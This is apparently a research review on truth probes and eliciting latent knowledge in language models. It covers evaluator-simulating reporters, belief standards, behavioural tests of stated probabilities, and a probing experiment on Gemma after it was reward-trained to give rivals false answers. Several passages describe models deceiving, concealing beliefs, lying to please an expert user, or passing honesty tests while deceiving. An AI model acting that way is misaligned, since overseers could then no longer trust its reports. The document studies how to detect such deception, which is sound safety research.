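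The method can fail when a system's questions go beyond what its evaluator can judge. In Friedl and colleagues' example, an engineer trains an AI to predict whether pieces of code are correct, and every label in the training set is right. The AI might learn to report whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. The two policies earn the same score in training and differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will be dishonest. The first result establishes only a risk, and it concerns strategies that judge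 agents by their behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings, such as probes.

### What an overseer can do with a false belief

The owner of the vault wants to know whether she still has her diamond. If the system honestly but wrongly reports that the diamond is on the pedestal, she is no better off than if the system had deceived her. One might conclude that a method fails at its only important purpose if it elicits false beliefs.

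One reason for this view is that no elicitation method can supply a fact the system doesn't have. Friedl and colleagues observe that truthfulness may be too much to ask of an agent that doesn't know everything about its environment, whereas honesty is always attainable. Requiring truth also makes a method hard to judge, because a direct translator that reported the predictor's beliefs perfectly would still fail whenever the predictor was wrong. Researchers who have trained a model to believe something false face this problem directly. On the non-factive reading, a probe that reports the implanted belief is working correctly.

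False beliefs can also be useful to an overseer. Friedl and colleagues mention that astronomers inferred Neptune's existence and position from irregularities in Uranus's orbit before anyone had identified the planet through a telescope. When Johann Galle observed it in 1846, he found that the calculated position was off by 1 degree. The astronomers' belief about Neptune's position was strictly false, so nobody could have known it, but it was still extremely valuable to Galle when he was deciding where to point his telescope. A rule that discards every belief that isn't exactly true would lose useful beliefs like this one.

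Entirely mistaken beliefs are useful in a different way, because they help show what has gone wrong. Suppose the system reports that the diamond is in the vault, but the owner opens it and finds the pedestal empty. If the reporter is honest, the predictor was fooled, and she should improve its sensors or its training. If the reporter simulates people, the predictor may have represented the theft correctly. Making the predictor more accurate wouldn't help then, because the reporter would still answer as a person would. Scoring answers only by whether they are true doesn't distinguish between these two failures.

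None of this helps the owner while the vault is closed, because she needs the system to be right as well as honest, and an honest system can still be wrong. The non-factive reading lets her investigate honesty and accuracy separately. She can test how well the predictor models the vault by comparing its predictions with later footage, even if she can't check the reporter's answers about what happens off camera. Good predictions of footage are only indirect evidence about the diamond, and Theorem 4.1 applies only if the system's observations determine where it is. She may have no way to establish that they do. But anyone who insists that latent knowledge must be true has to establish the same thing before claiming that the system has any.

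## The view that probes read neither knowledge nor belief

On both readings of "latent knowledge", a successful probe finds something the model treats as true. The two readings differ on whether it also has to be true. On a third view, a probe may find information that the model does not treat as true or false.

A language model's activations may carry information about truth in the way a tree's rings carry information about its age. A forester can count the rings, but the tree has no belief about how old it is. Suppose false sentences tend to combine words that seldom occur together in the training text, and the activations reflect how unusual each combination is. A probe could then sort sentences fairly well by truth, even if the model never used the difference to judge whether anything is true. The probe would not have found latent knowledge, and "latent belief" would also be too strong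 a term for what it reads.

The possibility that probes read neither knowledge nor belief is hard to rule out, because a supervised probe may track anything that correlates with its labels. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that such labels bring in information from outside the model, which makes it harder to interpret a probe's output as the model's own belief.

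### Carrying information and taking it to be true

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) explains that most philosophical theories of what an internal state represents appeal to information, use, or both. On information-based theories, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. For example, certain neurons represent edges because they fire when an edge is in view. On use-based theories, what a state represents depends on its effect on later processing and behaviour. If amplifying a pattern of activations makes a model talk about cats, that is some evidence that the pattern represents cats. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein similarly examine a model's internal representations separately from its dispositions to act.

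A probe's accuracy is evidence that a model's activations contain some information, not that the model uses it. To test for use, a researcher can change the activations and observe the model's behavior. Chalmers describes such an experiment on a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. Their probes could detect from the activations whether, for instance, square e4 held a black tile. When they altered the activations to match a white tile there, the network chose moves better suited to a white tile, so it had evidently been using the information.

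Even a representation that a model uses may not be a belief. A propositional attitude combines a proposition, such as that it is raining, with an attitude towards it, such as believing, wanting or supposing. Someone can suppose that it is raining to work out that a match would be cancelled, without believing that it is. If a model reasons through the same hypothetical, a probe might detect a representation of rain, but this wouldn't establish that the model believes it is raining. Chalmers thinks probes suit belief-like attitudes, but he sees no obvious way to extend them to goals.

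Some philosophers would object that language models have no minds and therefore no beliefs for a probe to find. Chalmers tries to bypass this dispute with what he calls generalized propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. These attitudes can be mistaken, as beliefs can. He takes a model's giving the same wrong answer stably as a sign of a false belief, while an answer that changes with the wording suggests that the model has no stable belief on the matter. (Some statements may also be neither true nor false for a model.)

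The thermostat meets this modest standard partly because its reading switches the heating on, whereas the number of rings in a tree has no comparable effect on the tree. If what a probe reads likewise has no such effect in the model, it falls short of belief even by the standards of someone who readily attributes beliefs to machines.

### Four standards for a belief representation

According to *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), a probe would also have to find a mechanism by which a model marks a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and then uses that mark to determine what it writes. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that a representation can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They leave open whether any language model has a representation that meets them.

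Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs. A direction in the activations that tracked how formal a sentence sounds would fail, because it would correctly classify only about half of a balanced set of simple true and false statements.

Coherence requires the readings to be consistent with one another. If "Paris is in France" reads as true, "Paris is not in France" should read as false, and a rewording that keeps the meaning should get the same reading. The method should also work on combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". A direction that responded only to "Paris" and "France" appearing together would fail, because it would give the sentence and its negation the same reading. In earlier experiments, Herrmann and Levinstein found that existing probes failed on sentences with "not".

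A researcher can check whether a representation is coherent without knowing the correct answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent representation should not give a high probability to both "even" and "odd". However, many things other than belief are coherent, including what would be true in an imaginary world.

Uniformity requires the same method of reading to work across subjects. A direction fails this requirement if it separates true from false statements about the sizes of numbers but not about the locations of cities. It also fails if its sign flips between the two subjects, because a researcher would need to know in advance which way to read it. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model might track the truth by a different mechanism for each subject. It would then have beliefs in some sense,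 but no single representation of them. A failure of uniformity is therefore weaker evidence against belief than a failure of use.

Use requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output, as one relies on a belief. Suppose a user going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then shifts the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the "false" end of the candidate direction. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. If it still recommends the umbrella after many such changes, the representation fails this standard, however accurate it is. One unsuccessful change isn't conclusive, because the model might hold the same information in another layer.

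Use is the hardest of the four standards to test. When researchers change a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, they can expect the model to continue with "is" instead of "are", but the effect of changing a belief depends on what else is going on in the model. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, true beliefs would help a model that aims to deceive as much as one that aims to inform, but the two would write different things. Marks and Tegmark tested a limited kind of use by altering activations and checking how well a model could still classify statements as true or false. A change in those classifications would not establish that the representation guides the model's advice or decisions.

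### Accuracy as a standard for beliefs that can be false

Herrmann and Levinstein require belief representations to be accurate. Their main argument is that beliefs should help explain why language models perform so well. A model that believes umbrellas keep people dry, for example, can give good advice about rain. If a representation is wrong about most simple matters and the model performs just as well, calling that representation a belief doesn't help explain the performance. False beliefs are still beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein want to identify them eventually, but they treat true ones as a starting point.

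They compare the standard with the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity for interpreting speakers of an unknown language. The interpreter has to assume that the speakers are right about most obvious things, such as whether it is raining or there are chairs in the room. Otherwise she couldn't connect their words to the world. Once she has worked out their word for rain, she can discover that one of them wrongly thinks it is raining in the next valley.

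People can likewise test accuracy only on questions whose answers they know and expect the model to know too. They can't test it on whether humans have free will or whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct, although they might particularly like to know what a model thinks about such questions.

An alternative is to require reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, which would be fairer to a model whose developers had trained it on misleading evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein reject this mainly because truth is easier to check. It is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after training on most of the high-quality text on the internet. They allow that reasonableness may suit models trained on specially selected or synthetic text, which would include a model that researchers deliberately trained on false documents.

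The accuracy standard does not support the factive reading of "latent knowledge", because it applies mainly where a model's beliefs are likely to be true. Meeting the standard also does not prove that a representation reflects the model's beliefs, since the representation could be accurate on every easy question and still be unrelated to what the model believes about a hard one.

### Beliefs among other representations

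In *Two Challenges for ELK*, Derek Shiller describes how this could happen in the vault with the diamond. He supposes for simplicity that the AI stores its representations somewhat like sentences in a book. A reporter has to pick out the sentences the AI believes from those it stores for other reasons. To protect the diamond, the AI might keep track of what a thief thinks is happening, what a guard thinks, and even what another highly capable AI with access to the same sensors would conclude.

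The imaginary AI might agree with the real one in nearly every training case. A reporter that had learned to read the imaginary AI's conclusions would then score almost as well as one that read the real AI's beliefs, but it could mislead the owner as soon as the two differed. Unlike the human simulator of Christiano and colleagues, which computes what a person would conclude, this reporter reads a misleading representation that is already inside the AI.

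Such a representation could be accurate, coherent and uniform. It might also pass a careless test of use, because the AI relies on it for something. Suppose the AI believes that the diamond is in a robber's pack and that the guard thinks it is still on the pedestal. If a researcher altered the representation of the guard's opinion, the AI would change its prediction of where the guard will walk, but it would still look for the diamond in the robber's pack. Herrmann and Levinstein require that the AI use a representation in a role appropriate for belief, which excludes the representation of the guard's opinion. But a researcher can apply that requirement only after working out which role a representation plays.

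Shiller also imagines an AI whose conclusions depend on several specialised parts with their own opinions. He compares the reporter's task to finding out what the US Senate collectively believes. Asking Senator Joe Manchin might have worked well for a time, but not after the balance of the Senate changed. A probe might similarly read one part of a model that usually agrees with the whole.

His other challenge concerns beliefs that an AI doesn't represent explicitly. A reporter may have to infer some of these from context, as film viewers infer how much time has passed between two scenes. The reporter might then give a sensible guess of its own instead of the AI's view. A linear probe is less exposed to this risk, since it computes only a weighted sum, but it may miss beliefs spread over many parts of a model.

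### The reply from behaviour

All these difficulties arise in the search for a particular internal state. Interpretationists think that a system can have beliefs without any such state. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) presents the position as the claim that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. A model could then have beliefs even if every truth probe so far had detected something else.

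The position is contentious as a theory of belief, but one can use its definition without accepting the theory. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers defines "quasi-belief" in the same way, purely as a stipulation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the systems people talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* defends the more moderate position that the study of internal states must also draw on behavioural evidence.

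Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that behaviour would reveal much about a language model's beliefs. An experimenter can learn whether a person thinks rain is likely by offering a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it doesn't. But nobody can pay a language model, and it is unclear whether the model would want the money. Two studies from 2026 avoid this problem by making no assumption about which outcomes a model prefers.

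Yamin and colleagues gave models descriptions of patients and asked, in separate conversations, for the probability of a disease and for a decision. The model could diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. Let x be the description, θ the patient's true condition (1 for ill, 0 for healthy), P_E(θ | x) the probability the model states and a its decision. If the stated probability is the belief on which the model acts, then

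a ⊥ θ | P_E(θ | x).

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "given". The formula means that once we know the model's stated probability, knowing its decision doesn't further help us predict whether the patient is ill.

Suppose a model states a probability of 30% for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses the disease in 40 of them and rules it out in 60. If 20 of the 40 and 30 of the 60 turn out to be ill, the condition holds, because half of each group is ill. The model's 30% was too low, but its decisions don't suggest that it had a better estimate. If instead 30 of the 40 and 20 of the 60 are ill, the rates are 75% and 33%, so the decisions contain information about the patients that the stated probabilities leave out. Yamin and colleagues say that such models must "know more than they say". The test concerns belief rather than truth, since a stated probability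 can be badly wrong and still pass.

The formula follows from a fairly loose idea of rationality. The agent tends to choose actions with higher expected value, with some randomness, and an action's value depends only on the action and the patient's true condition. So the description can affect the decision only through the agent's belief about that condition. Once that belief is fixed, any remaining variation in the decisions is random and can't separate ill patients from healthy ones. If the decisions do separate them with the stated probability held fixed, no agent of this kind could hold the stated probabilities as its beliefs, whatever its preferences.

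Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (at two reasoning levels), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks, including ones on structural heart disease and fever in children. The condition failed in all 16 combinations of model and task, though often by a small amount. Adding a model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning level.

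They also required the model's decisions to shift towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill as the stated probability of illness rises. Nine of the combinations clearly met this requirement, and one, Llama on fever, clearly violated it. But a model can pass without holding the belief it states. A model that stated random probabilities and made random decisions would satisfy the independence formula without any belief about the patient, and a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass both tests.

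Smolin and Wilder do not treat any one answer as the model's belief. They presented nine models with 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they collected 16 responses, consisting of a numerical probability, two rough judgments of likelihood and 13 yes-or-no decisions. They then inferred a single number z between 0 and 1, the latent belief, that would best account for the responses. For each decision j, they assumed that

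logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Here a_j = 1 means that the model answers "yes", and the researchers estimate α_j and β_j from other cases. Because β_j must be positive, a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. This restriction makes the test informative, since a sufficiently flexible formula could encode almost any behaviour in one number.

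To test the idea, Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of a model's responses and predicted the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. The predictions also remained accurate for types of question and subject areas that the formula had not been fitted to. Using two latent numbers instead of one did not detectably improve them.

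In the best models, the stated probability alone kept over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance achieved by using all the other responses. This figure doesn't measure how often the models' beliefs were true. For example, if all the other responses together ordered 90% of pairs correctly, the stated probability alone would order more than 86% correctly. For weaker models, the stated probability was a considerably poorer guide.

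Weaker models also responded differently to equivalent questions. A bet that gains two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't is worth taking when the event's probability is above one third. A model should therefore give the same answer when offered this bet as when told to say "yes" if the probability is above one third, but weaker models often accepted the bet only at a higher probability. The strongest models largely avoided this inconsistency.

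### From behaviour back to probes

These results make it hard to argue that capable models' answers are too disconnected to express beliefs, at least in short decision problems with two possible states of the world. But neither study looked at activations. The latent belief z is estimated from a model's responses, and it would predict them equally well whether they came from one internal representation or many scattered processes. Smolin and Wilder explicitly leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state.

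They also found that a model's belief can depend on the reasoning it has just written. When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times, differences between the reasoning texts accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities the models then stated. A probe that reads a model's activations for a bare sentence may therefore detect something different from the belief the model acts on after reasoning.

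A model's decisions are stronger evidence than a probe's readings that the model uses information missing from its stated probabilities. If its decisions separate ill patients from healthy ones better than those probabilities do, the model must have used additional information in deciding. A probe that separates the patients better shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not have used it.

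Suppose a patient is ill and a probe reads "ill", but all of a model's responses treat him as healthy. The simplest explanation is that the model carries information about the illness without taking the patient to be ill. But a model that believed he was ill and consistently concealed it would produce the same responses and probe reading. ELK was meant for this second kind of model, which the behavioural tests can't distinguish from the first. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to find something the model does that depends on the information, such as steering the conversation away from a blood test that would reveal the illness.

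## What a probe learns from labels of true and false

A probe can fit ground-truth labels well by tracking the truth, the model's beliefs or some other feature that tends to accompany both.

Suppose a model is mistaken about 50 of 1,000 test statements. A perfect truth reader scores 100% against the ground-truth labels, and a perfect belief reader scores 95%. A probe that scores 97% is wrong about 30 statements. If all 30 are among the model's mistakes, the probe is right about the other 20 mistakes. It then agrees with the model on 980 statements and with the truth on 970, so it's slightly closer to a belief reader. But if only 10 of the 30 are among the model's mistakes and the model is right about the other 20, the probe is right about 40 of the model's 50 mistakes and agrees with the model on only 940 statements.

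The overall score is the same in both cases, but the score on the 50 mistakes is 40% in the first and 80% in the second. A probe that perfectly tracked truth would score 100% on those statements, one that perfectly tracked the model's beliefs would score 0%, and random guessing would score about 50%. With so few statements, random guessing would get 20 or fewer right about one time in ten, so a score of 40% is only weak evidence that the probe follows the model's beliefs.

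Even the probe that is right about 20 of the model's mistakes can't just be reading the model's beliefs with some random noise, since noise would usually push its score below 95%. It might be responding to the model's confidence. If the model only slightly favors some of its wrong answers, a probe with a slightly different threshold could classify them correctly.

### Two sets of labels

To compute a score on the mistakes, a researcher has to know both what is true and what the model believes. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that probing research has generally ignored the difference. People label a dataset using their own knowledge of the world, which gives a distribution of labels G_D. The model might label the same statements differently based on its training, which gives a distribution G_M. Earlier methods assume the two distributions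 are the same.

Their example is the sentence "The city of Bissau is in Congo". It is false, but a particular model might think it is true or might never have encountered Bissau. In either case, a probe trained on the label "false" learns about the labeler's choices, which may not match the model's own view.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore define truth from the model's side. Let K be what the model absorbed in training, φ a statement and ¬φ its negation. For the model, φ is

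- true if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ,
- false if P(¬φ | K) ≥ ξ,
- neither if both values are below their thresholds.

Suppose both thresholds are 0.8. If K gives "Sydney is the capital of Australia" a support of 0.9, the statement counts as true for the model, although it is false. They call K "internal probabilistic knowledge", so they use "knowledge" in a non-factive sense. In ordinary probability theory, P(φ | K) and P(¬φ | K) must add up to 1, but they reject that assumption for language models. A sentence about an unknown town may have little support, and so may its negation. P is therefore easier to think of as a degree of support than as a probability.

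They also object to the usual reading of a probe's score as a degree of belief. Applying the function σ to a score doesn't make it one, because a score of 0.5 might mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't distinguish the relevant activations.

The sAwMIL probe classifies statements as true, false or neither. Most truth probes use only the last token, but sAwMIL receives the activations at every token and selects the few that carry a signal. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing before "Latvia" can be true or false, so training treats only tokens from that word onwards as possible positive examples. Three linear classifiers each separate one of these classes from the other two, and a further step combines their outputs into a probability for each class. Conformal prediction then turns these probabilities into a set of labels that contains the correct label with at least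 a chosen probability, such as 90%.

They built three datasets for training and testing, in which about half of the sentences contain "not".

| Dataset | Source of true and false statements | True | False | Neither | Example of "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City Locations | Geographical database | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." |
| Medical Indications | Drug database | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia." |
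| Word Definitions | Online dictionary | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | "Kharter is not a synonym of a greging." |

The "neither" statements use names that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad generated themselves, so it is very unlikely that a model has learned anything about them.

They tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Three probes trained only on true and false statements got moderate scores, carried over poorly from one dataset to another, and often confidently classified statements about invented things as true or false. When asked directly, the models tended to overuse one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, chose "false" too often. The two probes trained on all three classes (true, false and neither) did substantially better, and sAwMIL carried over best. Part of their advantage is expected, because their training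 data included invented names, while the two-class probes could indicate "neither" only through low confidence.

The directions that sAwMIL found for true and false were not exact opposites, so a statement can score low on the "true" direction without scoring high on the "false" one. A probe with a single direction can't represent this. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also shifted activations along each probe's direction and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct word than that of a random word. The standardised effect was 0.439 for sAwMIL's "true" direction and 0.155 for the difference between the means of true and false statements. Another two-class probe reached 0.411 even though it worked poorly on new subjects, so a large effect on the output doesn't guarantee that a direction will generalise.

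Their probe, sAwMIL, only partly avoids their own objection. Like any other supervised probe, it learns from human labels. If a model wrongly places Bissau in Congo, sAwMIL is still trained on the model's activations for that claim with the label "false". The guarantee from conformal prediction also concerns the human labels. A 90% guarantee means that the predicted set will contain the database's answer at least 90% of the time, but it doesn't directly measure how confident the model is. The steering test also depends on which word is correct, regardless of which word the model prefers.

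The third class does help with ignorance, though there is no such class for misconceptions. If a model has never encountered Bissau, its activations may resemble those for invented cities, and sAwMIL can label a statement about Bissau "neither" where a two-class probe would have to choose true or false. The evaluation would count this sensible answer as an error if the database labels the statement false. Invented names may also differ from unfamiliar real ones, for example by being oddly spelled, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that these stand-ins for missing knowledge need further validation.

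### Labels that agree on every training case

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a single-author preprint from September, gives a general form of the ambiguity. If two labels agree on every training case, fitting a probe to either one is the same computation and produces the same weights, so the training data can't show which label the probe reads. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

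The experiment uses a simple game. The model's instructions state a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to give allies the true bit and rivals the opposite one. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials might read either. With rivals they always differ. Swapping the two labels reverses every pair that AUROC compares, so on rival trials

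AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(true bit).

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave a false answer on every rival trial in the evaluation. On rival trials, a probe fitted on ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit and 0.994 for the prescribed answer, averaged over three training runs. The rival activations still contained the true bit, since a probe fitted to it on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations.

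Jayabahu notes several limits to the comparison. The second probe had about 700 training examples instead of 350, including labeled rival trials, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole improvement. The instructions state the bit outright, so the probe may be reading a copy of it that persists in the activations. The results therefore concern whether someone can decode the bit, not whether the model believes or uses it. Because this model always gave the prescribed answer, the experiment also can't show whether the first probe followed the prescribed answer or the one the model actually gave.

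A probe trained on aliased labels may still follow the right one. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, yet probes fitted on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit on rival trials. In another comparison, Jayabahu applied two probes to the same activations from Llama-3.1-8B, one fitted under the prompt in question and the other under a reference prompt. Both correctly classified every held-out ally trial, where the labels agree. On the rival trials, where the labels differ, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986, so perfect accuracy on ally trials didn't predict accuracy on rival trials.

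The same argument applies to truth and belief, because their labels agree on every statement the model gets right and are opposite on its mistakes. If the mistakes include both true statements the model rejects and false ones it accepts, a probe with an AUROC of 0.2 for truth on those mistakes has one of 0.8 for the model's beliefs.

Adding the model's known mistakes to the training data can make training favour a probe that reads belief or one that reads truth, depending on whether a researcher labels the mistakes by what the model believes or by what is true. A probe trained on ground-truth labels can succeed on new mistakes only if the activations contain the right answer even though the model doesn't accept it. A few mistakes may not help much, because a probe with 4,096 weights can fit 50 unusual labels through accidental features of those sentences that wouldn't carry over to other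 mistakes. Researchers can obtain many known mistakes at once by implanting false beliefs in a model.

### Separating truth from likelihood

Besides truth and belief, a probe could be learning how likely a sentence is, because a language model tends to give the words of true sentences a high probability. Marks and Tegmark examined this possibility in 2023 using LLaMA-2 models. For simple sentences about cities, they found a correlation of 0.85 between a sentence's truth and the log-probability that the largest model assigned to it. For sentences that translate a Spanish word into English, the correlation was 0.95.

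The word "not" reverses this relationship. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns France the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. The correlation was −0.63 for negated city sentences and −0.89 for negated translations. A probe that detected likelihood would therefore tend to classify true negated sentences as false and false ones as true.

Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to detect likelihood. They took 10,000 passages that made no factual claim and ended each with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes were accurate on the plain Spanish translations but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less likely than false ones. The models' activations therefore contain information related to truth beyond how probable a text is.

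A subtler possibility is that a probe could learn close association, such as that between Beijing and China. Association matches the truth in "Beijing is in China" but not in "Beijing is not in China". In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false city sentences was reversed when the sentences were negated, as one would expect if those layers mainly represented association. The directions lined up in later layers. Probes trained on both plain and negated sentences also did better on negated sentences about translation. This fits the argument about aliasing, because truth and association disagree in the negated sentences.

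Marks and Tegmark also moved the activations of false statements along each probe's direction and measured how far the model's verdict shifted from "FALSE" to "TRUE". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model calls the altered false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the probes trained on plain and negated city sentences scored 0.85 when they used the difference between the two means and 0.33 when they used logistic regression, although both kinds classified statements about equally well. The likelihood direction scored 0.70 when computed from the means, even though it was a poor guide to truth. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this result, which makes a successful intervention weaker evidence that a direction represents truth.

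These checks don't separate truth from what people commonly believe. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, expect truth probes to capture an overlap between the two, because models learn largely by imitating text that people wrote. Testing on the model's mistakes may not help, because if the model shares a popular misconception, a probe that reads the model's beliefs and one that reads common opinion would give the same result. To tell them apart, a researcher needs misconceptions that the model does not share. If a model firmly takes Canberra to be the capital of Australia, a probe that reads its beliefs should label "Sydney is the capital of Australia" false, while one that reads common opinion might label it true.

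### How far truth directions carry over

Researchers can rule out many unwanted features by training a probe on one subject and testing it on another. A feature that happens to accompany truth in sentences about cities is unlikely to do so in arithmetic. Studies from 2025 and 2026 reached different conclusions about how well probes do on such tests.

As a control, Bao and colleagues trained probes on statements about animals using a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the model's real weights, so the probes were finding something the model had acquired in training. They then trained probes on plain statements about six subjects and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on every subject for Llama-2-7B and succeeded on every subject for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues conclude that weaker models lack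 a consistent truth direction, though they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low standard.

Other results are less favourable. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes generally fail on new tasks and that the directions for different tasks are orthogonal, or at right angles to each other. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reworded statements from four datasets so that they kept their meaning but looked less like the models' training text. It concludes that truthfulness representations "rely on superficial resemblance".

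The direction a probe learns can depend on the wording around a statement. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare sentences with probes trained on the same sentences after the question "Is the following correct?". For simple factual sentences, the directions the two probes learned were almost at right angles in many layers. Some probes still worked well on other kinds of sentences. One trained on sums with a single operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, had an average AUROC of 0.96 on sentences about cities. But a probe trained on sentences that count how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 on the same kind of sentence with five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city sentences scored 0.82.

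A common direction may exist even when a probe fails in this way. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that a probe trained on one subject may mix a general direction with features specific to that subject. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on statements whose truth depended on definitions, facts about the world, logic, the content of a work of fiction, or ethical judgment. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others. These probes almost entirely failed on two further datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55, but a single probe trained on all the data did well on every dataset.

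The apparent right angles may also come partly from how researchers compare directions. The activations in this model have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 100 of them. When Ying and colleagues gave more weight to the dimensions with more variation, the similarity between two probes' directions accounted for 98% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data, compared with 56% for the standard measure.

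The two datasets on which the probes failed are particularly relevant to belief. In one, the model was told to pretend to be a dishonest person, and true statements were labeled "lie" because they contradicted what the user expected. These labels reverse the truth, so an AUROC of 0.55 on them corresponds to 0.45 for truth. A single instruction was therefore enough to bring the probes close to chance on both the "lie" labels and truth.

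For the other dataset, Ying and colleagues first recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. They then repeated the questions, adding that the user was an expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to that answer, they counted it as a lie to please the user. These labels depend on the model's own earlier answer rather than an answer key, so they are closer to labels of belief. But a model might also defer to an expert because its belief has changed. A probe that read beliefs perfectly would then correctly classify the new answer as true, which would lower its score on this dataset.

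The probe may also assemble a general direction that the model never uses. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting activations along most of the subject-specific directions made the model slightly better at preferring correct answers to incorrect ones, while shifting them along the general direction made it slightly worse. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction might be a sum of specific ones, in which case it could help people monitor a model even though the model doesn't use it.

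Probes may also fail on harder tasks because the model can't do the task itself. A model that can't work out (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) while reading it has no belief about the result for a probe to find. Poulis and colleagues did not compare their probes with the models' answers, so their results on harder arithmetic may reflect the limits of the models as much as those of the probes.

Success on a new subject doesn't show whether a probe tracks truth or the model's beliefs either, unless the test includes the model's mistakes. Bao and colleagues sampled Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions, 55.3% of which were correct. A probe trained on simple factual statements rated 80.3% of the answers true, and 64.1% of those were correct, so it accepted about 93% of the correct answers and about 65% of the wrong ones. A probe that tracked truth well would accept far fewer wrong answers. The result would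 fit a probe that tracks belief if the model believed most of its wrong answers, but some of them were probably guesses, and the researchers didn't record which.

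## What a probe finds without labels

If annotators share a misconception, a probe trained on their labels may learn to repeat it, and nobody would notice if the test labels contained the same mistake. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore tried to do without labels. They also worried that a model trained to imitate human text may reproduce human errors in its output, and that a model trained to please human raters may make errors the raters can't detect.

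Probing without labels also seems suited to reading a model's beliefs, including the false ones. Schouten and Bloem (2025) point out in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* that such a method doesn't assume that the model agrees with people about what is true.

### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method of Burns and colleagues, relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. The researcher starts with a list of questions without answer labels and turns each one into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer. For example, x+ is "Is Sydney the capital of Australia? Yes" and x− is the same question followed by "No". A statement and its negation can also form a pair. The model processes both texts, and the researcher records its activations at the last token, φ(x+) and φ(x−).

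The two sets of activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and also because one text is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, CCS subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each of them, and does the same for "No":

φ̃(x+) = φ(x+) − μ+ and φ̃(x−) = φ(x−) − μ−.

Suppose that along some direction, "Yes" texts measure 11 when true and 9 when false, while "No" texts measure −9 when true and −11 when false. If "Yes" is the right answer to half the questions, the "Yes" texts average 10 and the "No" texts average −10. After subtracting each group's average from its members, every true text measures 1 and every false text measures −1.

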